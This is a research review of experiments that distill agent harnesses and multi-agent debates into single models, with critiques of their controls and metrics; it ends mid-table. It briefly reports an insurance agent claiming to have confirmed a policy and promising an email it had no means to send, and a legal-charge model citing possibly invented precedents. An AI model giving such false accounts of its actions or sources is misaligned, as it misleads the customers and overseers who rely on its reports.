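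With $C(x)$ as the context that the harness builds for question $x$, $\hat y$ as the student's unaided answer, and $\tilde\theta$ as the frozen weights, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot \mid C(x), \hat y_{<n})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<n})\big)\right].$$

Zhao and colleagues call this reverse KL, but their formula puts the teacher first, which makes it forward KL. The order matters when reusing the method on tasks where several answers are acceptable.

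A second harness handles mathematics. During training, a planner sees the reference solution and writes a short outline. The teacher's context contains the problem and the outline but not the solution. At test time, the planner works from the problem alone.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on the classification tasks, in percent:

| Method | Criminal charges (F1) | Reaction types (accuracy) |
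|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no harness | 55.3 | 30.1 |
| Untrained, with harness | 60.2 | 79.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, no harness | 62.4 | 90.0 |
| Distillation from the correct answer | 64.3 | 88.0 |
| Harness distillation, no harness at test | 69.5 | 90.8 |
| Harness distillation, harness put back | 68.4 | 83.6 |

The distilled model without the harness beat the untrained model with it by almost 12 points on reaction types. Reinforcement learning got nearly the same score without using the harness, so the labeled training questions were probably enough to produce most of that gain. The results on criminal charges are better evidence for the harness, since distilling it beat the two rival methods by 5 and 7 points. However, the reported score for every method is its best from any point in training, which inflates the trained models' results.

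In mathematics, the harness raised the untrained model's average score on single attempts from 25.6 to 43.5 percent. The researchers scored the trained models on eight attempts per problem, so their results can't be used to calculate how much of that 18-point gain the student kept. Harness distillation averaged 69.5 percent on this measure, about 3 points more than reinforcement learning or distillation from the correct answer.

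Putting the harness back lowered accuracy on reaction types by 7.2 points and made little difference in mathematics. In one criminal case that Zhao and colleagues describe, two men fought with a third, who had heart disease and died of a cardiac event that the fight triggered. The correct charge was negligent homicide. Without the harness, the trained model weighed that charge against intentional injury and listed both. With the harness, the five most similar cases supplied to the model all involved intentional injury, and the cases meant to challenge its draft covered unrelated crimes such as trespass, rape, murder and theft. The model answered only "intentional injury" and scored zero.

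The loss didn't prevent this because it has no term for the student's behavior inside the harness. No-Context Anchoring adds such a term for prompts, and something similar might help here. But with the harness, the trained model still outscored the untrained one, 83.6 to 79.0, so training hadn't destroyed the ability to use retrieved cases. The weights had probably become a better guide to the answer than the retrieved cases.

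### Withdrawing control one layer at a time

Removing a whole harness at once makes it hard to tell which part the model still needs. *Harness Annealing* (Yang, Chai and Wen, 2026) divided its harness into four levels, each of which includes everything in the level below it. The model answered questions about a code repository that it could search and read but not change.

| Level | What the software adds | What the model must decide without it |
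|---|---|---|
| $H_1$ | Search and reading tools, execution safeguards, a token budget | (never removed) |
| $H_2$ | Recent history, a progress ledger, detection of repeated actions | What it has found and what is missing |
| $H_3$ | A fixed workflow: locate, read, connect, answer | When to move to the next stage |
| $H_4$ | Checks on the draft answer, with up to two repair searches | Whether to revise, look further or finish |

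Suppose the checker at $H_4$ rejects a draft and the model then opens another file. Fine-tuning on that record teaches the model to open a file after a rejection, but not to notice a weak draft itself, because the rejection was part of the input. Yang and colleagues therefore rewrote each record so that the model had to write the judgment, for instance that the draft lacks support, before acting. They used fixed rules to generate these judgments from recorded interactions of GPT-5.5 working at each of the four levels.

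Training started with records from the full harness. Three further stages added records without the checker, then without the workflow, and finally with only the tools. Each of these stages also replayed some earlier records, and the first two removed some of the harness's cues from the new records. The training used rank-64 LoRA adapters, the type of update that did badly on flowcharts.

They measured a model's dependence on the harness by

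$$\mathrm{HGap}(\pi, i, j) = S(\pi, H_i) - S(\pi, H_j), \qquad i > j,$$

where $S(\pi, H)$ is the score of model $\pi$ under harness level $H$. A positive gap means that the extra software still helps. Each cell below gives the score out of 100 with tools alone, then with the full harness, on the benchmarks SWE-QA and SWE-QA-Pro:

| Training so far | 9B, SWE-QA | 9B, SWE-QA-Pro | 35B, SWE-QA | 35B, SWE-QA-Pro |
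|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.93 / 66.79 | 57.96 / 66.39 | 78.14 / 76.23 | 72.16 / 73.53 |
| Full-harness records | 71.99 / 75.70 | 74.64 / 78.25 | 80.60 / 81.15 | 81.82 / 83.95 |
| Plus records without the checker | 77.41 / 75.66 | 77.06 / 77.54 | 80.33 / 79.71 | 79.88 / 82.03 |
| Plus records without the workflow | 77.00 / 76.45 | 77.73 / 78.30 | 81.00 / 80.42 | 83.18 / 81.85 |
| Plus tools-only records | 76.30 / 74.16 | 77.12 / 77.47 | 80.51 / 81.03 | 81.06 / 81.77 |

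Before training, the 9B model scored 6.86 points higher on SWE-QA with the full harness than with tools alone. Training on full-harness records reduced this gap to 3.71 points, and two stages later the model scored 0.55 points higher with tools alone. Over those two stages, the tools-only score rose by 5.01 points on SWE-QA and 3.09 on SWE-QA-Pro. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the earlier training on full-harness records.

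The 35B model gained only 0.40 and 1.36 points over the same two stages. It had less to learn from the harness, which lowered its SWE-QA score before any training and raised its SWE-QA-Pro score by just 1.4 points. The last stage of annealing lowered the tools-only score in all four columns. Each model had one training run, so differences of a point or so may be noise, but the results don't suggest that more withdrawal always helps.

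A shrinking gap can also be misleading. The 9B model's gap on SWE-QA became more negative in the last stage because its score with the full harness fell by 2.3 points, while its tools-only score fell by less. The researchers therefore consider the gap together with the scores.

A control for annealing trained the 9B model only on tools-only records from the start, with the same rewriting. The model scored 72.48 on SWE-QA and 77.52 on SWE-QA-Pro with tools only. Annealing did clearly better on SWE-QA but only 0.2 points better on SWE-QA-Pro, and the annealed models had also trained for longer. The rewriting seems to have mattered much more than annealing. Fine-tuning on complete full-harness transcripts without rewriting cut the 9B model's tools-only score on SWE-QA from 59.93 to 16.51. The recipes with and without rewriting also differ in how many tokens they supervise and how many updates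 they make, so making decisions explicit through rewriting may not account for the whole difference.

As in the flowchart experiments, the judge was the model whose output the students had copied, in this case GPT-5.5. It compared each answer with a reference answer but did not see what the answering model had read, so it could not tell an answer based on evidence from a good guess.

### Improving a harness by search before absorbing it

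In the work described so far, people designed the harness. Two other projects had software improve the harness, trained the model on the result, and then went back to a simpler harness.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoIn*, started with a plain harness for answering questions about long documents. For each of 23 kinds of task, Claude Opus 4.7 read records of failed attempts and proposed changes to the instructions, tools or control code. The researchers tested three candidates in each of ten rounds and kept the best one. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then worked under the improved harness, and GLM-5.2 rewrote Qwen's fully successful attempts so that they made sense without that harness. The researchers trained Qwen on 12,035 rewritten examples and returned it to the plain harness.

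In one example of the rewriting, the original reasoning was that "Step 0" put a document in the "SHORT bucket", so a certain route was mandatory. The new reasoning was that the document was short enough to read in full before deciding whether to search further. The rewriting kept the choice of strategy but removed the reference to a rule that the plain harness doesn't have.

| Training | Familiar kinds of task, % passed | Six unfamiliar benchmarks, % passed |
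|---|---|---|
| None | 35.96 | 18.99 |
| Successful attempts under the plain harness | 37.83 | 18.36 |
| Attempts under the improved harness, not rewritten | 45.00 | 19.67 |
| Attempts under the improved harness, rewritten | 46.83 | 28.20 |

The second row is a good control because it used the same number of examples. Training on successful attempts alone did little, and most of the gain on familiar tasks came from the improved harness. Rewriting mattered mainly for unfamiliar tasks. Without it, the model cited instructions that no longer existed and called a tool it didn't have. It also ran out of turns on 19.4 percent of the unfamiliar questions, compared with 6.1 percent with rewriting. GLM-5.2 also corrected wrong citations and removed failed searches, so some of the benefit may come from cleaner examples.

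The gain on familiar tasks is probably somewhat inflated, because Dou and colleagues chose each harness by its score on the same 100 questions per category that they later used as the test. The unfamiliar benchmarks don't have this problem. When the Qwen model proposed and rewrote everything itself, it still passed 42.04 percent of the familiar tasks but only 18.90 percent of the unfamiliar ones, no better than before training. Transfer to new kinds of task may therefore have depended on help from stronger models.

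The other project, *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The model's harness uses a language model to rewrite the user's request, check the picture against a list of yes-or-no questions, and try again up to four times. The harness also accumulates "skills", written advice on how to turn requests into better prompts.

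Once the skills had stopped improving, the researchers trained the image generator. For a request $q$ and the prompt $p$ that the harness finally chose, the student sees only $q$ and the teacher sees both. At each partly denoised picture $x_k$ that the student itself produces, the two models predict how the picture should change next, and training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert v_\theta(x_k, q) - v_{\bar\theta}(x_k, [q; p])\big\rVert^2,$$

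where $v$ is the predicted change and $\bar\theta$ is a slowly updated average of the student's weights. The researchers then deleted the skills and let the harness accumulate new ones around the trained generator. Average scores over four benchmarks were:

| Generator | No harness | Harness without skills | Harness with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.52 | 79.28 | 81.83 |
| Trained | 65.09 | 82.33 | 84.16 (new skills) |

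They define the internalization gap as

$$\delta = J(H_\emptyset; \pi_{\theta'}) - J(H_{r^*}; \pi_\theta),$$

the score of the trained generator in a harness without skills minus the score of the original generator in the harness with its best skills. Here it is $82.33 - 81.83 = +0.50$. A value near zero means that the trained generator does as well without the skills as the original did with them.

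The comparison behind this gap is a much weaker test than removing the harness, because it keeps the language model that rewrites prompts and checks pictures. Skills had added only 2.55 points, while the rest of the harness had added 18.76. Without the harness, the trained generator recovered 4.57 of those combined 21.31 points, about a fifth. The average gap is also positive only because of R2I-Bench, where it was +4.27. It was slightly negative on the other three benchmarks.

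The content of the prompts mattered. When the teacher received prompts from other requests, the student scored 61.05 without a harness, barely above the original model. New skills then raised the average by another 1.83 points but lowered the R2I-Bench score from 73.68 to 69.45. After only one cycle of training and resetting, it is unclear whether more cycles would keep producing gains.

### What moved into the weights and what stayed outside

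The evidence that planning moved into the weights is fairly good. In one mathematics problem from Zhao and colleagues, the student has to count the ways to write 10 as a sum of two powers of two, with 2 + 8 and 8 + 2 counted separately. During training, the harness's plan included the point that order matters. The distilled student later raised this point unprompted and solved the problem in seven of eight attempts, while a student distilled from the correct solution failed all eight. Zhao and colleagues picked this problem as an illustration, but the result is consistent with the small average lead in mathematics.

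Checking transferred less completely. After distillation from the harness that retrieves similar cases, the student cited a specific past case in 97.5 percent of its answers about criminal charges, even though it could no longer consult any cases. Students trained by the other methods rarely did so. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the student learned the form of the procedure but not the contents of the case bank. The model that graded these answers looked only for a citation and didn't check whether the case existed. In legal work, citing half-remembered or invented precedents would be worse than citing none.

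To test whether the 9B model had learned when to stop, Yang and colleagues took 395 decision points from its successful runs, deleted the harness's instructions and messages, and checked whether the model made the same choice to continue or finish as in the original run. Agreement, measured by F1, rose from 64.4 to 87.8 over the three stages of annealing. The model could see the original run's reasoning each time, so the test measures the final choice more than the reasoning behind it. In a full run on one question, the earlier version kept repeating a search, while the annealed model changed its approach and answered. But it cited a function with the right name from the wrong file, so it had learned to stop but had not reliably learned when it had enough evidence.

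Every level of that experiment kept the reading and search tools, execution safeguards and token budgets. Training can teach a model when to use a tool, but the tool must still be available. Safeguards are useful partly because they are independent of the model. A program that limits the number of steps ends the run whatever the model does, whereas a trained tendency to stop can fail in the situations where a limit is needed. Zhao and colleagues warn that a model that has learned to do what its harness did can run without the safety checks usually built into external workflows, and they recommend keeping human review for high-stakes uses.

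Distillation can't move evidence into a model's weights if that evidence doesn't exist until the model is in use. The insurance agent trained by Dennis and colleagues told a customer whose car had been stolen that it had confirmed her policy and would email a rental authorization within the hour. It had no policy database and no way to send email, yet the conversation received top marks. A working version would still need software to look up the policy and send the authorization.

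Zhao and colleagues suggest running a harness without its privileged information, such as reference solutions or labeled cases, to estimate in advance how much of the harness's benefit can move into the model's weights. If most of the gain remains, it comes from how the harness organizes the reasoning, which training can probably absorb.

The image experiments fit this distinction. On GenEval and GenEval2, which test whether a picture contains the right combination of objects, the trained generator alone recovered 33 and 38 percent of the full harness's gain. On WISE and R2I-Bench, which test knowledge and reasoning, it recovered 19 and 15 percent. The harness relied on GPT-5.6 Terra to work out what a request implied on these two benchmarks, and most of that knowledge stayed in the language model.

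## Experiments that train one model on the work of a group

Models that debate a problem can affect one another only through messages, so they write down nearly everything. A developer can save that record and train a single student on it. A harness, by contrast, is hard to distill partly because its program makes many decisions without writing them down.

### How a debate becomes training data

Most of these experiments use a similar debate. Several models answer a question independently, then each sees the others' reasoning and answers again. This repeats until they agree or reach a limit of three or four rounds.

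Suppose the question is what a $40 ticket costs after its price rises by 25 percent and then falls by 20 percent. Models B and C calculate that the price goes up to $50 and back down to $40. Model A subtracts one percentage from the other and answers $42. In the second round, A reads the other solutions, calculates the discount as 20 percent of $50, or $10, and changes its answer to $40. The record now contains a final answer, two solutions that were right from the start, a wrong solution, and a solution that corrects an earlier mistake. With an answer key, a program can sort them.

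Sorting the debates by the answer key makes the training data more accurate than the group was. If all three models had settled on the wrong answer, $42, the developer would have thrown the debate away. Some of what the student learns therefore comes from the answer key.

Corrections are the most distinctive product of a debate, but they are hard to train on because they respond to messages that the student won't have. A student trained on A's second solution might learn to write "B is right about the second discount" when there is no B. A model trained by Dou and colleagues made a similar mistake when it cited harness instructions that no longer existed.

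### Discussions as graphs

In *MAGDI*, Chen, Saha and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2 discuss 1,000 problems from each of five benchmarks, three on commonsense and science questions and two on mathematics. They stored each discussion as a graph. Each node is a solution, marked right or wrong, and arrows run from each solution to the later solutions by models that had read it. One round of discussion produces six nodes and nine arrows.

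The main student was Mistral-7B-Instruct, and its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}^{+} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}^{-} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{I}.$$

$\mathcal{L}^{+}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the right solutions. For $\mathcal{L}^{-}$, the student gives each solution a score between −1 and 1, and the term $\max(0,\,1 - s^{+} + s^{-})$ penalizes the student unless a right solution scores at least one point above a wrong one. For $\mathcal{L}_{I}$, a small extra network combines the student's internal representation of each solution with those of its neighbors in the graph, then predicts whether the solution is right. The researchers remove this network after training, and at test time the student receives only the question.

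| What the student learned from | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 46.17 |
| GPT-4's right solutions | 52.27 |
| All three models' right solutions from before the discussion | 53.77 |
| Plus right solutions from during the discussion | 54.81 |
| Plus wrong solutions | 55.47 |
| Plus the graph | 56.88 |

Solutions that the teachers wrote before seeing each other's work accounted for 7.6 points of the 10.7-point gain. The three teachers agreed immediately on 2,533 of the 5,000 problems, so there was no discussion to learn from on those.

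The students in the later rows also trained on more text. GPT-4 alone supplied at most 1,000 solutions per benchmark, while three models supplied up to 3,000 before any discussion. On MATH, the full record had about 8,000 solutions, both right and wrong. The experiment did not include a student trained on three GPT-4 solutions per problem, which would have been a fairer comparison.

The results on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, also suggest that the amount of text mattered. Discussion raised accuracy by 1.4 points, from GPT-4's 90.7 percent to 92.1, yet the student trained on the full discussions beat the student trained on GPT-4's output by 4.9 points. A weak student has more room to improve than GPT-4 does, but the group's small advantage in accuracy is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

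There is better evidence that several teachers make a student's reasoning more varied. Chen and colleagues had each model answer every GSM8K question ten times and took the most common answer. This raised the untrained model's accuracy by 4.4 points, the GPT-4 student's by 11.2 and the MAGDI student's by 15.2. Voting helps only if the answers differ and the right one is the most common.

### A student that joins the debate

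A student that learns from other models' discussions gets no feedback on its own mistakes. In *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*, Zhou, Huang and Liao (2025) therefore had the student, again Mistral-7B-Instruct, debate with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. After each round, the models with wrong answers wrote reflections on their mistakes, and the models with right answers gave them written feedback.

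Training had two stages. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on right solutions, without the debate in the prompt. The second used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response to another. The prompt $d$ contained the question and the previous round's answers, reflections and feedback, while $y_w$ was a right response to that prompt and $y_l$ a wrong one. The loss is

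$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid d)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid d)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid d)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid d)}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the student as it was after the first stage, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the student raises the probability of the right response more than that of the wrong one. Since the debate stays in the prompt, this stage isn't context distillation. The student practices responding to criticism, then takes a test in which nobody criticizes it.

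| What the student learned from | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 23.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro's solutions | 31.83 |
| GPT-4o's solutions | 33.92 |
| Claude 3.5's solutions | 35.21 |
| These debates, using MAGDI's method | 27.15 |
| These debates, first stage only | 36.00 |
| These debates, both stages | 38.16 |

The averages cover MATH and three science subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark. Claude's solutions alone produced about four fifths of the full method's gain. Training on correct solutions from the debates added only 0.8 points, and the preference stage added another 2.2.

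In the fifth row, MAGDI's student did worse than all three students with a single teacher, which reverses MAGDI's main result. Zhou and colleagues, who re-ran MAGDI with the official code, suspect that its three losses don't work well together on this data. Another possible cause is poorly chosen loss weights for the new subjects, since Chen and colleagues had set the weights separately for each dataset. Either way, the advantage of learning from a graph of the discussion seems fragile.

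### Five agents compressed into two small models

*SMAGDi* (Aluru, Malik and colleagues, 2025) changed both the group and the student. Five copies of Llama 3.1-8B debated in the roles of a lawyer, a scientist, a mathematician, an ethicist and a historian, and the roles that had done better on training examples got more influence. The student was a pair of 3-billion-parameter models, one that broke each question into smaller questions and one that answered them. A fourth loss kept the two models' internal representations similar.

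A 6-billion-parameter student kept 88 percent of the accuracy of a 40-billion-parameter system. The scores below are percentages on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| System | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Five 8B agents in debate | 84.2 | 76.4 |
| One 8B model, fine-tuned | 77.9 | 69.4 |
| SMAGDi student (two 3B models) | 74.6 | 66.1 |
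| MAGDI student (3B) | 68.3 | 64.0 |
| One 3B model, fine-tuned | 67.9 | 62.4 |

The 40 billion figure is the same 8 billion parameters counted five times, because the agents differ only in their prompts. A computer could run the whole debate with one copy in memory. The student's saving is instead in how much text the models generate, which Aluru and colleagues did not measure.

The 88 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because an ordinary fine-tuned 3B model kept 81 percent without learning from a group. The debate itself added six or seven points over a single 8B model, but the student scored more than three points below that single model on both tests. A developer who could run 8 billion parameters instead of 6 would have done better to use the single 8B model without the debate.

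The student beat the fine-tuned 3B model by 6.7 and 3.7 points. But it had twice the parameters, and it went through the training data seven times for StrategyQA and four times for MMLU, while the fine-tuned model went through it once. Each result comes from a single run.

### One model that plays every role

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Agents*, trained one model to perform the group's roles. They converted each run of an existing multi-agent system into a single transcript and fine-tuned the model on these transcripts. For instance, instead of a planner, a searcher and a critic exchanging messages, the student writes the plan, calls the search tool, and then writes the criticism itself. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

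This method comes closer than the others to training a model on the group's procedure, since the division of labor appears in the student's own output, though the tools stay outside the model. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require web searches and several steps, the student averaged 55.3 percent, against 53.2 for the best of three other tool-using agents. The comparison didn't include the groups that supplied the transcripts, so we can't tell from this result how much of a group's ability the student kept. Reinforcement learning may also have produced much of the gain. OPPO, the electronics company whose researchers built the system, offers the training data for both stages on its *Chain-of-Agents* page (2025), so other researchers could test how much each stage contributed.

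### AgentArk's three ways of learning from a debate

*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on this question. Five copies of one model debated each problem for up to three rounds, and another agent summarized the final answer. The problems came from three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, MATH and MetaMathQA) and one dataset of medical exam questions (MedMCQA). The paper reports 120 experiments, which is the number of possible combinations of its two large teachers, five students of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, four training sets and three training strategies.

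Luo and colleagues gave priority to traces in which an agent made a mistake, read the others' criticism and then reached the right answer. Qwen2.5-72B checked each final answer against the answer key and also picked out correct solutions that used different approaches. The paper doesn't report what share of the selected traces contain a correction. Its count of correct traces comes to six per question for every teacher, even on medical questions that one of the teachers, Qwen3-8B, answers correctly only about 60 percent of the time when working alone, so the count probably dates from before the filtering.

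The first strategy, reasoning-enhanced fine-tuning, has the student imitate a successful trace $r$ and then the verified answer $y^*$ to question $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RSFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_t \mid r_{<t}, x) + \log p_\theta(y^* \mid r, x)\right].$$

The second, data augmentation, uses up to three different right traces for each question, and averages over them:

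$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DA}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, r_i, x).$$

As written, this formula treats each trace $r_i$ as given and trains the student only on the text after it. In the accompanying description, the student learns the traces themselves, which makes more sense.

The third strategy, process-aware distillation, has two stages:

1. A reward model learns to score individual reasoning steps. For each step $r_t^{+}$ that fits the debate's consensus, it sees a set $\mathcal{N}_t$ of less consistent steps from other agents and minimizes
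$$-\sum_t \log \frac{e^{\sigma(R(r_t^{+}))/\tau}}{\sum_{r \in \{r_t^{+}\} \cup \mathcal{N}_t} e^{\sigma(R(r))/\tau}},$$
where $R$ is the score and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates good steps from bad ones.
2. The student writes several answers to each question. The reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

This third strategy uses the debate only to shape the judge, not as an example for the student to imitate, much as the second half of Constitutional AI uses its written principles.

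### A gain of 4.8 percent

Luo and colleagues report that the students improved on a single agent by 4.8 percent on average and were only slightly worse than a debating group. The 4.8 percent is a relative gain. It matches the average for process-aware distillation from Qwen3-32B over the five students and two tests, GSM8K and MedMCQA, where it amounts to about 2.5 percentage points. The table gives the average change for each strategy with that teacher, in points:

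| Strategy | GSM8K | GSM8K without Gemma-7B | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-enhanced fine-tuning | +1.3 | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| Data augmentation | +4.2 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Process-aware distillation | +3.1 | +0.9 | +1.8 |

One student, Gemma-7B, accounts for about half of the average gain from process-aware distillation, which falls from 2.5 points to 1.4 without it. Gemma-7B's GSM8K score rose by 12 points, from a very low 51.1 percent. The gain depended on the teacher, and was only 2.0 points with Gemma3-27B and 1.2 with Qwen3-8B. Gemma-7B also improved as much on school mathematics after training on debates about medicine as after training on debates about school mathematics. It therefore probably didn't learn much mathematics, and a change in how it sets out its work or states its final answer would explain the gain better.

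Gains averaged 1 to 3 percent outside the training domain and 4 to 6 percent within it, and the largest single gains were 7 and 30 percent, respectively. After training on GSM8K alone, Qwen3-8B's F1 score on meeting summarization rose from 14.9 to 17.8, but the smallest student transferred less well to tasks of this kind.

Raising the number of debating agents from 5 to 10 and then 20 brought modest, shrinking gains for Qwen3-8B and none for Qwen3-0.6B, which sometimes got worse. Luo and colleagues attribute the smaller model's results to its limited capacity to absorb longer and more varied reasoning. That is plausible, but they omitted error bars because repeating the runs would have cost too much, so some of these changes may be noise.

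The paper's claim that the reward model's size matters more than the student's has weak support. Replacing a 0.6B reward model with an 8B one changed average scores by less than 0.2 points in all four comparisons.

### Training on final answers alone

Luo and colleagues motivate their method with the failure of training on answers without reasoning. Each student in the table was trained and tested on the same dataset, and the process-aware students learned from Qwen3-32B's debates. The scores are percentages.

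| Student | GSM8K, untrained | GSM8K, answers only | GSM8K, process-aware | MedMCQA, untrained | MedMCQA, answers only | MedMCQA, process-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 75.28 | 63.61 | 76.88 | 56.90 | 60.44 | 60.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.17 | 81.35 | 89.05 | 59.65 | 63.02 | 63.12 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.10 | 56.56 | 63.07 | 49.29 | 57.06 | 50.77 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.14 | 59.59 | 70.36 | 42.34 | 49.53 | 44.46 |
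| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.93 | 37.91 | 42.84 | 32.20 | 38.90 | 34.36 |

In mathematics, four of the five students got worse, probably because training on bare answers taught them to skip the working they needed. In medicine, all five improved. The three weakest did much better than with process-aware distillation, and the other two did about as well with either method. A medical exam question often depends on a fact that a student can memorize, so the debate added less.

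The answers also came from the datasets, not from the debating agents. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning helps in mathematics, but it doesn't test whether a student can learn from a group's conclusions alone.

### The missing student with one strong teacher

When a student model improves after learning from a debate among five copies of a 32-billion-parameter model, the cause could be the debate or just a teacher stronger than the student. Separating these explanations requires a second student trained on one copy working alone. *AgentArk* and *SMAGDi* don't include this comparison. *MAGDI* and *Debate, Reflect, and Distill* do, but their debates supplied more solutions per question than the single teacher did.

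A fair control would use as much computation as the group. Five agents debating for three rounds write 15 solutions, so the control would sample 15 independent solutions from the same model, filter them with the same answer key, and train the same student on the correct ones. Without such a control, a gain over the untrained model shows that distillation works, but not that the group was necessary.

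Some of AgentArk's side experiments come close to this control. One replaced debate with self-consistency, in which a model answers several times independently and takes the majority answer. Luo and colleagues report that students still improved, though the samples never interacted. Another used on-policy self-distillation, which involves no group, and raised the GSM8K score by 0.99 points, compared with 1.62 for process-aware distillation. The difference is about eight answers on a test of about 1,300 questions.

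The cleanest test of whether a group's advantage can be transferred into a model's weights uses the same model as teacher and student, as ordinary context distillation often does. AgentArk includes this case, with five copies of Qwen3-8B teaching Qwen3-8B. Process-aware distillation raised the student's average score by 0.25 points on GSM8K and 0.09 on MedMCQA, while the other two strategies lowered it on both. The tables don't give the score of the five copies in debate, so there may have been little advantage to transfer. Still, the result is no evidence that a model internalized the benefit of debating with itself.

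AgentArk's own strategies also used unequal amounts of computation. For an 8B student, reasoning-enhanced fine-tuning took about 6 hours on one GPU, while process-aware distillation took about 20 hours on eight, or roughly 27 times as many GPU-hours. Some of process-aware distillation's lead may come from the extra training.

The student takes less compute to run than the group, whatever the results of these controls. MAGDI's student wrote an average of 217 tokens per question, compared with 970 for the discussion among its three teachers, and was a far smaller model. A developer who only wants a cheap model with better reasoning may not care where the gain came from, but should probably try one strong teacher first.

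### What the students learned to do

The students answer more accurately, by a modest amount in AgentArk and by more in the experiments with much stronger teachers. Accuracy doesn't show whether they also learned to correct themselves or learned something of how the group interacts, so those claims need other measurements.

*Debate, Reflect, and Distill* includes the most direct test of self-correction. After answering the physics questions, the trained student reviewed its answers and could change them. Accuracy rose from 34.77 to 36.92 percent, or to 37.54 percent when the student played the role of a teacher criticizing someone else's work. The percentages fit a test of 325 questions, so these gains are seven and nine more correct answers. Students trained without the reflections and feedback reached only about 31 percent after the same review.

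Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reflections and feedback taught the student to correct itself. But they don't report the first-answer accuracy of the students trained without that material, which may have started with worse answers and gained just as much from reviewing them. They also don't report how much the untrained model gains from reviewing its work, so the test can't show whether the student could already correct itself before training.

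In AgentArk, a language model rated the students' reasoning on 100 examples per dataset. Its average rating for checking intermediate steps rose from 2.41 for the single agent to 4.07 after process-aware distillation, and for finding errors from 1.97 to 2.78. Text that looks careful can get a high rating even if its checks catch nothing.

The example Luo and colleagues chose to illustrate the change doesn't show self-correction either. In a problem about colored eggs, the single model found the right total, 27, then kept doubting it because it had somehow settled on 24. The distilled student worked out 27 and stopped. All five debating agents had also gotten 27 immediately. The student second-guesses less here, which helps on an easy problem but resembles the loss of hesitation that Kaur and colleagues found harmful on hard ones.

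The evidence that students learned the interaction itself is weakest. Chen and colleagues tested whether the pattern of arrows in their graphs mattered. Connecting every solution to every other lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.2 points, so the student benefited from knowing which solutions came from neighboring rounds. Removing the arrows' direction, which showed who was responding to whom, changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points. The graph network's task was to label solutions right or wrong, so the student never had to reproduce an exchange. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which removing or disturbing the structure of a group of agents reduced performance only slightly. They conclude that the benefit comes from the reasoning that a group elicits, whatever its structure.

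Chain-of-Agents students write out an exchange between roles. A researcher could test whether the exchange matters by deleting the critic's part and checking whether accuracy falls. For the other students, a researcher could look for two competing solutions in the reasoning and check whether the student ever abandons the first for good reason. The model would need the same test before it is trained on the group's work, because some reasoning models develop a kind of internal dialogue without such training. Even a student that passed would lack any information that only the other members had, which is one of the formal limits on replacing a group with one model.

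## Studies of debate inside a single model's reasoning

Some models write reasoning that reads like a discussion among several people, although nobody trained them on a group's output. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. While rewording a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a phrase, objected that it added something "which wasn't in the original", and later settled on a different verb. Kim and colleagues call such reasoning a "society of thought" and argue that it partly explains why these models answer more accurately.

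### Counting the signs of a conversation

Kim and colleagues compared each reasoning model with a counterpart that had ordinary instruction training. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, as do QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, so differences within a pair come from later training. These four models and two Llama models attempted 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each trace (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), counting how often the model asked and answered a question, shifted perspective, set perspectives in conflict, or reconciled them.

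Reasoning models write much longer traces, which leave more room for any behavior to appear. The researchers therefore estimated, in simplified form,

$$Y_{ij} = \beta\,\mathrm{Model}_{ij} + \gamma\log(\mathrm{Len}_{ij}) + \mu_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if trace $j$ on problem $i$ shows the behavior more than once and 0 otherwise, $\mathrm{Len}_{ij}$ is the trace's length in words, and $\mu_i$ accounts for the effect of the problem itself. The difference between the two models is $\beta$. The table gives $\beta$ in percentage points, along with the intraclass correlation between Gemini's counts and a human rater's, where 1 is perfect agreement.

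| Behavior | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen-2.5-32B | Agreement with human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
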